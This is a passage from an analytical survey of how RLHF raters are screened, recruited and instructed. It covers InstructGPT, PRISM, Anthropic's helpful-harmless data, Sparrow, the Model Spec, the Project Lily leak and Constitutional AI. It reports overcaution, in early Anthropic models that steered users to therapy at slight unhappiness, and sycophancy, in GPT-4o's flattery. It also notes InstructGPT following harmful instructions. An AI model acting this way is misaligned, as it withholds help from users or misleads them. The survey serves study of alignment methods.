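The effect in the example follows from assumptions about who applies, so it needs checking against real raters. The closest thing to a check comes from InstructGPT's held-out raters, who took no screening test. Ouyang and colleagues found that these raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the raters who had produced the training data, and concluded that the model was not merely overfitted to its own raters' preferences. This counts in favour of the screening, because if the tests had picked people with unusual tastes, unscreened contractors should have liked the outputs less.

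But GPT-3 was easy to beat. The project's own raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it about 85% of the time, and GPT-3 more often missed the task or made up facts. Types A and B in the invented example hardly differ on clear items, so both would choose the better model in such a comparison. The held-out raters also came from the same two suppliers as the training raters, so both groups left out anyone those suppliers didn't reach. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that researchers still need to study broader groups of users, as well as inputs on which people disagree.

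In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had been left out. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop of about three points suggests that a reward model learns mostly what raters have in common and only a little about individuals.

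All five groups had passed the same screening, however, so what they have in common may include whatever the test selected for. In the invented example, a reward model that always picks the gold label would match a screened rater about 86% of the time on the original mix of items, and would do equally well on another screened group. It would match a type B rater 69% of the time. Splitting the screened raters into groups would never reveal that 17-point drop. Researchers would have to collect judgments from the candidates they turned away to find it, and none of the projects described so far reports training a reward model on those judgments.

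The agreement rates are more surprising, because InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other less often (72.6%) than its held-out raters did (77.3%). The margins of error that Ouyang and colleagues give (1.5 and 1.3 points) are too small to explain the gap. Screening on agreement with one set of researchers should make raters agree more with each other, and in the invented example it raises the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same answer from about 73% to 77%.

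This is evidence against the idea that screening produced a uniform team. The search for people sensitive to different cultural groups may have widened the range of views, or the soft cutoffs may have turned few people away. The two groups being compared may also have judged pairs of different difficulty, in which case we can infer little about the people from the figures. In any case, the result does not support the idea that OpenAI's test made its raters more consistent.

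### Trained raters against outsiders

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared how two groups of raters judged the same 209 pairs of answers. One group was made up of highly educated in-house raters at the Chinese company Baichuan AI who had been through several rounds of training. The company hired the other group from the general public. The prompts covered general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and similar subjects, and raters could judge the first answer better than the second, worse, or equally good.

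The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one response and the other called a tie. When Yan and colleagues set ties aside, the groups were consistent on 77% and opposed on 6.5%. On prompts like these, swapping trained raters for outsiders would seldom have reversed a label. It would more often have changed which pairs had a label, because projects such as InstructGPT discard ties.

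Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed about them. GPT-4 matched the trained raters on 64% and the outsiders on 44%. The trained raters may have noticed real errors that the outsiders missed, which is fairly likely on mathematics problems. But GPT-4 was itself trained on human preferences and may share the habits of professional raters, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they were right. The two groups also differed in both education and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of education, training or screening. And prompts about tables and mathematics are mostly clear items, on which the invented example predicts little difference between careful people.

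### How judgments vary with background

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest body of evidence on contested subjects. For the dataset, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated their answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants received no guidelines on what a good answer looks like, and were asked to devote some conversations to their own values and some to controversial matters.

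Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model. Most wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with values had an average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Most of these participants would agree with each other on a screening test about factual accuracy, but they would be divided on a test about values.

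The ranking of the models also depended on who was judging. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were almost tied, so projects with teams of 40 raters may not be able to rank such models reliably.

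Participants wrote their own prompts, so a model could also rank low in a region because it was bad at the subjects people there raised. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by finding clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People in these clusters still differed in which answers they preferred.

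Comparisons are cleaner when many raters judge the same fixed set of items. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collects safety judgments of chatbot conversations this way, records each rater's ethnicity, age group and gender, and stores the votes as distributions. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters are demographically balanced and the judgments cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. Unlike a single agreement score, such data can show whether disagreement is concentrated in one group. If 40% of raters call a conversation unsafe and they are spread evenly across groups, they may have been careless or may differ for personal reasons. If they come mostly from one group that performs as well as everyone else on clear items, carelessness is unlikely to explain their votes.

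*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how ratings differed between groups among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender, from a shared set of 1,761 answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, which would make them look larger than the differences on the five-point scale.

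A rater's group was nonetheless a poor predictor of their individual ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within each group, so women disagreed a great deal with other women, as did conservatives with other conservatives. The types in the invented example therefore don't correspond to demographic groups. A test could remove most type B raters without noticeably changing the proportions of men and women, so a developer that checks only its raters' demographics could miss the loss.

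### From rater groups to trained models

Differences between raters matter to users only if they affect the trained model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues studied this in finished language models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used controversial topics to test the reward models used to train them. The reward models were poorly aligned with several demographic groups and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Describing a target group in the prompt did not fix this. But measurements on finished reward models can't show whether a mismatch came from the rater pool, the instructions or the text used to train the underlying language model.

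Ali and colleagues isolated the effect of the raters by training otherwise identical models on different groups' ratings. They took equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, trained a separate model on each group's ratings using DPO, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

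These effects are fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. It applied one standard of emotional awareness to every model, so a model's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the people whose ratings trained it would like its answers less.

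Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping only the judgments on which raters agree. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, taking the majority's answer cut it by 16, and keeping only unanimous items cut it by 4. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The experiment only partly supports this. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the items, so the unanimous set must have been much smaller, and some of its poor result may reflect a lack of data. Having less data is also a drawback of strict agreement rules, but it is a separate problem from losing minority views.

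### The case for screening

An unscreened pool contains people who don't read the questions, like the nearly one in three workers who failed Zhang and colleagues' attention check. Suppose 30% of a pool answers at random. Support for the better answer on a clear item then falls from 90% to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%, and the Bradley-Terry gap between the two answers falls from 2.20 to 1.27. The reward model would learn that a sensible answer is only moderately better than a nonsensical one, which helps nobody, whatever their values.

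A second reason to screen raters is safety. A rater who doesn't recognise a coded insult will pass it as harmless, and a majority of such raters will outvote the one person who understood it. OpenAI tested candidates for the ability to recognise such content, which many people in a random sample of the public would probably lack. Other developers have given more weight to raters with proven judgement for similar reasons. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes how Menick and colleagues used a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts to deal with diverging feedback from a broader sample.

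Screening also makes a small, stable team possible. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept their group small so they could communicate closely with contractors who worked on the task full-time. These raters can ask what an instruction means and learn from the reply. But the researchers acknowledge that the group was clearly not representative of everyone the models affect.

An unscreened pool doesn't represent the public either, because it consists of people who use a particular freelance site, read English and accept the pay. If a developer dropped its entrance test, the data would reflect those people's preferences and their carelessness. The objection to screening by an overall agreement score is therefore fairly narrow. Such a score removes careful people along with careless ones, which a test on clear items largely avoids. Making the data represent the public would also require changing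 recruitment.

### Representative recruitment and its costs

The main alternative is to recruit a group of raters that matches a population. Researchers set quotas for traits such as age, gender and ethnicity in proportion to census figures. They can still apply a clear-item test, as long as they replace anyone who fails with someone from the same quota group.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 each. Prolific, the platform they used, needs at least 300 people for a sample it can call representative, which would cost about £3,150 before fees, a trivial sum for a large developer. The bigger drawback is that each participant works for little more than an hour. Participants rated about 18 sets of answers each on average, so covering InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts at that rate would take around 1,800 people. Nobody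 could teach that many people detailed guidelines or discuss hard cases with them, as OpenAI did with its 40 contractors. A representative sample also can't supply much specialist knowledge, since 300 adults would include few doctors.

Even then the match is rough. Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and only on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues still found some skew when they compared these samples with recent census data. Their full dataset covers 75 countries but leans towards White, Western and educated people and contains only English speakers. A company that hires contractors may also face a legal obstacle, as OpenAI did when it wanted a demographically mixed team. Few datasets link detailed profiles of people to their judgments, so *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, still uses PRISM's ratings from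 2023.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether using a more representative group of raters changes the trained model. Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members by sortition, which means drawing one group by lottery from the possible groups that meet set quotas. Sana and colleagues drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable ratings. The panel roughly matched American adults on seven attributes, including religion and education. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the panel's ratings alone and another on everyone's. In a second method, they kept every participant but weighted each one by the probability of being drawn for a panel.

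They then tested the models against 75 principles from an earlier project. About 1,000 Americans, recruited to be broadly representative, had proposed and voted on the principles. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on them and ranked the models' answers. Against the model trained on all participants, the panel's model won 61.8% of pairings and the weighted model won 52.0% (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

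The large gap between the two methods is a puzzle, because Sana and colleagues prove that they aim at the same thing on average. Write Lᵢ for the average loss on participant i's comparisons, πᵢ for the probability that the lottery picks that participant, and k for the panel's size. The loss for one panel is the sum of Lᵢ over its members, divided by k. Averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, this becomes

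expected panel loss = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

where the sum now runs over all participants. That is exactly the loss of the weighted method. If demographic balance explained the panel's success, weighting should have captured much of it, yet weighting gained 2 points over an even contest and the panel nearly 12.

Something besides balance probably contributed to the panel's result. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for the main result, and it may have been a lucky draw, which only testing several different panels could show. The panel's model also trained on each comparison many more times, because every model trained for the same number of steps and the panel supplied only 5,737 pairs, against 57,750 for the whole pool. Repetition is a less likely explanation, though, because the panel's model still ranked first when they retrained it for fewer steps. The panel was also less American than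 its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, because filling seven quotas from the available pool meant including people from elsewhere who fit the quota categories.

The small weighted result is therefore the better estimate of the effect of demographic balance alone here. It is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that people within a group disagree widely, which limits the effect of changing the groups' proportions.

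Representative recruitment also leaves some conflicts between people's preferences unresolved. Kirk and colleagues let small samples of participants choose a model for everyone and measured how much other people liked the choice. Larger samples chose better-liked models, and samples from one group tended to choose models that people outside it liked less. In the American data, though, the models chosen by 100 White participants suited the whole population better on average than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but suited non-White people worse. No model was the favourite of more than 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside three others.

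## How "helpful, harmless and honest" are written into instructions

Raters who passed OpenAI's screening test still had to learn what the company meant by "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues include long excerpts from the guide raters used to judge the finished InstructGPT models. The guide briefly defines each word, gives examples, and explains what to do when the criteria conflict. The researchers revised their instructions throughout the project, partly because they better understood what they wanted to measure and partly because some passages were confusing or inconsistent.

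### Definitions and examples

OpenAI defines a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. Some of the examples describe ordinary good writing, such as clear language without rambling. Others settle matters on which careful people could differ. Raters should reward an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. They should not assume that "football" means American football. If a user wants a polite reply to an email, the output should not invent an excuse for declining, but an email to Socrates may include made-up details.

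A truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead. A summary should add nothing to the source text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear", an evasion that a hurried rater could easily mistake for caution.

"Harmless" has the broadest definition. It rules out physical, psychological and social harm to people, damage to property or the environment, and harm to "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing". The examples are narrower: respect for other people, no abuse or threats, no bad real-world advice, no promotion of illegal activity, and no sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for. Under that last condition, a bloody scene in a horror story is acceptable if the user asked for it. None of the examples concerns institutions, so a rater comparing two satires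 of a central bank would have to make a political judgement about whether the bank is necessary to human wellbeing.

The definitions do not settle the career question either. Both answers respond to the request, and neither contains a falsehood or an obvious harm. Raters following OpenAI's guide could choose either one. A rater who suspects the writer really wants permission to leave could choose Answer B, because OpenAI asked for an answer to the question the user meant. Another could choose Answer A, because OpenAI also told raters not to reward outputs that assume facts outside the prompt, and the writer never mentioned leaving.

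### Trading one criterion against another

OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. But it told them to rank an output higher if it is much more helpful than the other and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

| Request | Output 1 | Output 2 | Ranked higher |
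|---|---|---|---|
| A plan for a weekend in Lisbon | A detailed itinerary with one wrong opening time | Three accurate but vague suggestions | Output 1, since all three conditions hold |
| Whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets | A thorough explanation with one small error | A brief, correct answer that recommends asking a pharmacist | Output 2, since medical advice is high-stakes |
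| Jokes mocking a colleague's accent | Ten jokes | A refusal, with an offer of jokes about office life | Output 2, since the jokes are more than slightly harmful |

The rule still requires a lot of judgement. It doesn't define "much" or "slightly", and its list of high-stakes domains ends with "etc.", so a rater must decide whether the list includes advice on giving up a job. If two outputs are about equally helpful but wrong or harmful in different ways, raters are supposed to ask which is more likely to hurt the people it affects most, and mark a tie if they can't tell. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters couldn't see the context in which anyone would read an output, so raters often couldn't have known which was more likely to cause harm.

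For borderline cases, OpenAI also told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". This test relies on the rater's own preference, but "customer assistant" limits it to a commercial setting, where people expect someone polite, careful and neutral. A friend might well advise you to prepare to leave your job, but most people would be surprised to hear that from a help desk. The test therefore probably favours Answer A, although the definitions of the three terms do not. In Coyne's scheme, the test combines evidence of what people like with an extension of the designers' judgement about what kind of product they are building.

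OpenAI wrote a stricter rule for a separate evaluation of toxic language, in which raters judged how respectfully and plausibly a model continued a sentence. If all the continuations were plausible, raters had to put the less toxic one first, even if another was slightly more plausible. This rule leaves less to the rater's judgment, but the guide contained a potentially confusing error. It first gave the plausibility scale as 0 to 2, then described a scale of 1 to 7, and later used a score of 2 as its example of a plausible sentence. On the 1 to 7 scale, a 2 would mean that the sentence was almost impossible to believe. The example was presumably left over from an earlier draft.

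### What OpenAI changed to make the terms usable

OpenAI made three substitutions in turning the ideal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant into questions for raters. One was to replace "honest" with "truthful", because nobody could observe what the model believed. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues still define an honest model as one that doesn't fabricate information or mislead the user, which already describes its outputs more than its beliefs. Their measurements were narrower still. They checked how often the model invented information in tasks such as summarising a given text, and how it did on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They concede that the two measures capture only a small part of truthfulness.

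This change let raters check an output against a source. But it leaves out the requirement, in Askell and colleagues' definition, that an honest assistant express the right degree of uncertainty. A model that correctly guesses a date and states it with complete confidence is truthful but not honest. Raters can also miss flattery, such as calling a weak poem moving, because it contains no false fact to mark.

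Partway through the project, OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because Ouyang and colleagues found that the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, insults from a chatbot could hurt someone, but a company could use the same insults to train a filter. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones that a rater could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class, or contained sexual or violent content. The final form had a quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven such yes-or-no questions, including whether the output gave harmful advice, expressed an opinion or expressed a moral judgement.

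The narrower questions are clearer, but they measure something other than harm. A violent scene in a novel counts as violent content although it harms nobody, while a polite and plausible explanation of how to defraud a relative contains no insult, sex or violence. Inappropriateness for a customer assistant distinguished InstructGPT from GPT-3, but violence, sexual content and denigration were too rare in customers' prompts to produce significant differences. The measure of harm that could distinguish the models was therefore largely a measure of fitness for customer service. Raters also still had to speculate about harm, because the trade-off rule required them to predict which output would hurt someone.

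The largest change was in the order of priorities. While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The published guide gives the later order, so anyone who uses it to interpret the training data gets the priorities backwards. Under the training order, Output 1 would probably have won all three of the invented comparisons, including the one about the accent, and the reward model would have been trained on those preferences.

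The researchers didn't put harmlessness first because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they thought that what a model refuses should depend on the application. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests. They left the problem for later work.

The reversal probably affected only a minority of the data. Raters marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and an ordinary request, such as one for a story about a frog, rarely requires a choice between helping and avoiding harm. The finished models also beat GPT-3 easily under the stricter evaluation guide, which suggests that the two orders agree on most pairs. Where they disagree, the training order seems to have prevailed. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that the models usually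 follow an instruction even if it could lead to harm. When asked to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### Anthropic's appeal to intuition

Anthropic's researchers saw less need for definitions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. On that view, a detailed definition loses some of the intuition the developer is paying for, so they largely let crowdworkers interpret the terms. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would offer as much value for money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

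The researchers did give workers fairly detailed guidance. They asked them to reward the kind of help they would get from a friend or an expert in the subject. Their guide graded sample replies to a question about introducing a new dog to a cat. One reply mentioned the assistant's son Cody and his experience on the farm, which the researchers called misleading and dishonest because an AI has no son. Another included an invented statistic about pet owners. The best gave sound advice and suggested a vet or trainer if problems persisted. In a second example, a user wanted the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, and the researchers told workers never to reward an exact figure, because the model couldn't have known it. These examples are gold labels with reasons attached, much like the feedback that Stiennon and colleagues gave new raters.

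Modeling the assistant on a friend or an expert could affect how raters judge contested items. A rater who pictures a friend has more reason to choose Answer B to the career question than one who pictures a customer assistant. Neither company compared the two wordings, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Anthropic kept the word "honest" in the question it asked workers, and told them that "lying isn't helpful". But the workers, like OpenAI's raters, were judging from the text, so the word gave them no new way to detect dishonesty. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although the guide warned that the assistant frequently made up websites. The researchers had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, and did not consider RLHF the best route to honesty.

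If workers define the terms, who they are matters more. Of the 115 general workers in Anthropic's demographic survey, 94 were White, and so were 19 of the 28 in the selected group. With a written definition of harm, researchers can at least instruct raters to consider people unlike themselves, as OpenAI did with its example about football. Anthropic's workers' views reached the data with less editing, but when workers disagreed with the researchers, nobody could easily tell a different opinion from a misreading of the task.

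For harmlessness, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and then choose the more harmful of its two replies. The conversation continued from that reply, so workers could keep pushing the model towards more harmful behaviour. An early version of the task asked for the less harmful reply, but this confused workers who were trying to produce harm, and they made mistakes. The main dataset has about 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 for helpfulness.

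Asking workers which reply is more harmful works well for finding weaknesses but provides little information about good behaviour. Suppose a user wants help with a burglary. One reply complies, a second says only "I can't answer that", and a third explains why the plan is wrong and asks why the user is considering it. Workers will pick the compliant reply as more harmful than either of the others, so it gets a low score. If they compare the two harmless replies, they may choose at random, which leaves the score gap near zero, or they may pick the third as more harmful because it is longer and engages with the crime. Either way, the reward model doesn't learn that the third reply is better than the second. Later turns make this worse, because each conversation continues from the worse reply and good responses rarely appear.

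Bai and colleagues found that this design led some of their early models to recommend therapy or professional help at any hint of unhappiness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and few replies are more harmless, while being helpful takes more skill. They partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply, so that models could learn to talk someone out of a harmful request.

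### Sparrow's 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, an assistant that answers questions and can cite web pages. The researchers wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless. They used "correct" instead of "honest" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They split these goals into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They took many of the rules about harm from published lists of online abuse and microaggressions, and consulted a DeepMind lawyer about legal, financial and medical advice. Each rule had to make sense on its own because raters saw a different one for each conversation.

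Sparrow's raters did two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies without being given a rule, so they still relied on their own general idea of a good answer. In the other, they read one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and said whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two sets of judgments and used both in reinforcement learning.

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether the specific rules were useful. Raters held 1,078 conversations with an untrained version of the assistant, about half aimed at one specific rule and half at a general rule against saying anything harmful. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 when a conversation counted as harmful if it broke any specific rule, and 0.37 for the general rule on the same conversations.

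A classifier also learned more from the same data when it was given specific rules. The researchers compared two classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen clean conversation. The one given the text of each rule reached 0.85, while the one trained only to recognise harm in general reached 0.77. With half the training data, the first still reached 0.81, higher than the general classifier with all of it. Collecting this data exposes raters to abuse, so needing less of it also benefits them.

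Specific rules can raise agreement among raters in two ways. They make it clearer what counts as a violation, and they can remove contested questions from the raters' task. People can easily agree on whether an assistant has offered financial advice. Whether it should is contested, but DeepMind had decided that before rating began. It had also decided that Sparrow must not claim to have "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs", a rule the researchers classified under harm. Compared with Anthropic's approach, a disagreement over a Sparrow rule is more likely to be a mistake, but the rules leave less room for the raters' own views.

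Any list of rules has gaps. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms that none of the specific rules covered, mostly dangerous information and misinformation, so a general question is worth keeping to find new rules. Adding rules can't catch problems that appear only across many conversations. Raters check one conversation at a time, so they can't see that an assistant hardly ever mentions women when people ask about notable scientists. On a stereotype test with ambiguous questions, the trained model's average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is even-handed and 1 means it always gives the stereotyped answer.

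*Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the criteria in another way. Crowdworkers mark whether each answer is harmful, considering 14 categories of harm, and compare pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. For a question about how to become a serial killer, they can mark the fuller, better organised answer as more helpful without endorsing it. The developer then weighs the two criteria during training, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to weigh them inside a single ranking, each with their own idea of what "slightly" means. This makes the trade-off at least consistent and lets the developer change it without hiring raters again, but raters no longer have a say in how much weight an increase in helpfulness gets.

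### The Model Spec and Project Lily

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. In the draft, the company said it intended to use the text as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who produce RLHF data. It had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from documentation already used for RLHF. It also said it was working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

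The InstructGPT researchers left open the problem that a reply can suit one application but not another. The Model Spec addresses it by ranking OpenAI's rules above the instructions of the business that builds a product, and those instructions above the user's. Suppose a company tells its mathematics tutor not to give away solutions, and a pupil asks for one. A rater who considered only the pupil's wishes would prefer the reply that supplies the solution, but a rater who follows the Model Spec should choose the one that gives a hint. The rater is then judging compliance with instructions, and their own taste matters little. Because the Model Spec is public, outsiders can at least argue with its standard, which they can't do with a private guide. But a rater with a few minutes per item can't consult a long document each time, so the guide they work from may be shorter and may differ from it.

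One such working guide became public through a leak in 2026. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. According to internal documents, they were training the chatbot to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree, and not to present itself as human. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the investigation, a contractor first writes down what the user was trying to accomplish and then scores several versions of the reply from 1 to 7. The contractor also sees a summary of the user's past interactions, sometimes including a location. This context should help contractors work out what the user wanted, which InstructGPT's raters had to infer from the prompt alone, but it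 clearly reduces users' privacy.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists more of the criteria. Reviewers check whether the reply answers the question, and mark it down for a patronising tone, too many emojis, flattery or "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Anthropic had objected to the son on the farm in its guide four years earlier, and Sparrow had a rule against claiming feelings, so developers have been fairly consistent on this point. Their position is easy to defend on grounds of honesty, though some lonely users would no doubt prefer the sympathetic version.

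Flattery is the best example of a preference that a developer has good reason to overrule. Many people enjoy praise and agreement, so raters who only reported which reply pleased them could teach the model to give more of both. Cox notes that several lawsuits blame users' suicides partly on the excessive sycophancy of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Those are allegations, but they explain why a company would tell raters to mark down a reply that its user enjoyed. The case for the other targets, fewer emojis and more restrained, professional language, is weaker because they are mostly a matter of taste, though Coyne would still let the designers decide them.

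The guide covers only part of "helpful, harmless and honest". Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and checks for dangerous conversations happen separately, according to Tom's Hardware. A fluent, modest, emoji-free answer with a subtle error could therefore score 7. This division makes sense if specialists check the facts elsewhere. One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. This is a single person's account, but it agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues admitted about their own instructions. As The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out, the leaked material does not identify the model OpenAI was training, so outsiders cannot compare the guide with its effects on a particular release.

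### AI raters

An AI rater is a language model that judges outputs in place of a person, following written principles. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is the best-known early example. The researchers first trained a helpful model on human comparisons that judged only helpfulness. For harmlessness, they showed a language model a prompt, two answers and a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. The model's probabilities for the two options became the label. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on human harmlessness labels.

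When the AI rater reasoned step by step before choosing, it was nearly always close to certain, and the researchers got better results by confining its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so an answer that the rater considered vastly better was recorded as only slightly preferred. The researchers chose this range because it made training work, and it doesn't reflect how any group of people had divided.

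AI raters don't tire, they can judge every pair by the same text, and a developer who rewrites a principle can relabel the whole dataset without retraining a team of contractors. Companies have kept using them. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox in September 2026 that it also uses human review to improve its models.

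Using an AI rater removes the entrance test and the threat of dismissal, but words such as "harmful" still need definitions. How the model interprets them depends on its training text and often on earlier human comparisons. Someone also has to choose the model, which is itself a form of screening. A common method is to measure how often each candidate agrees with human labels, as Ali and colleagues did to support their use of GPT-4o-mini as a scorer.

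The test from the invented example, with 35 clear items and 15 contested ones, can also be used on AI raters. Suppose model X matches the gold labels on 97% of the clear items and half of the contested ones, while model Y matches them on 91% of the clear items and 80% of the contested ones.

model X: (35 × 0.97 + 15 × 0.5) / 50 = 83%

model Y: (35 × 0.91 + 15 × 0.8) / 50 = 88%

A developer who chooses by total agreement will pick Y, even though Y makes three times as many mistakes on the clear items. Y scores higher because its judgments match the views of whoever wrote the labels. With human raters, a few people of type B passed the test and kept some dissent in the data, but here one model judges everything, so no other judge can disagree with it.

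As with human raters, it helps to score the clear items separately. On contested items, a developer who wants to represent the public can compare the AI rater's probabilities with the actual division of opinion. If 56% of a broad sample prefer an answer, a good AI rater would give that answer a probability near 56%. One that gives it 95% picks the same winner but represents the sample poorly. This check is only as broad as the group of people who supplied the labels. If they had to pass a test of agreement with the developer's staff, the developer will choose the AI rater that best reproduces the answers of people it had already selected for agreeing with it.

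## How instructions and training change raters' answers

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their raters different guides, but neither company reported how its raters would have answered using the other's guide. Academic researchers have run such comparisons, mostly on simpler material than chatbot replies. They give comparable groups the same items with different instructions, or give the same people the same items in two different forms, and measure how much the answers change.

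### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask raters for their own opinions, from prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply a policy whether or not they agree with it. For example, someone studying public opinion might use descriptive instructions to learn whether raters find a social media post hateful, while a site's moderator might use prescriptive ones to learn whether the post breaks the site's policy. They argue that anyone who builds a dataset should choose between the two. If the instructions don't make the choice clear, the labels neither measure opinion nor apply one policy consistently. Coyne has a similar worry about prompts like "Evaluate whether this output is offensive", which have too little detail to tell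 raters whether to give their own opinion or apply a policy.

To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 British workers on Mechanical Turk to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers picked posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, which left room for disagreement.

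| Group | Question | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this is hateful? Disregard what others might think. | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this meet the criteria for hate speech? Disregard your own feelings. (Detailed guidelines attached.) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this meet the criteria for hate speech? (One-sentence definition attached.) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

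Agreement of 74% gives a kappa of only 0.20 because the labels were lopsided. The two figures imply that the descriptive group used one of the two labels about 80% of the time. Raters picking at random in those proportions would agree on about 67% of posts.

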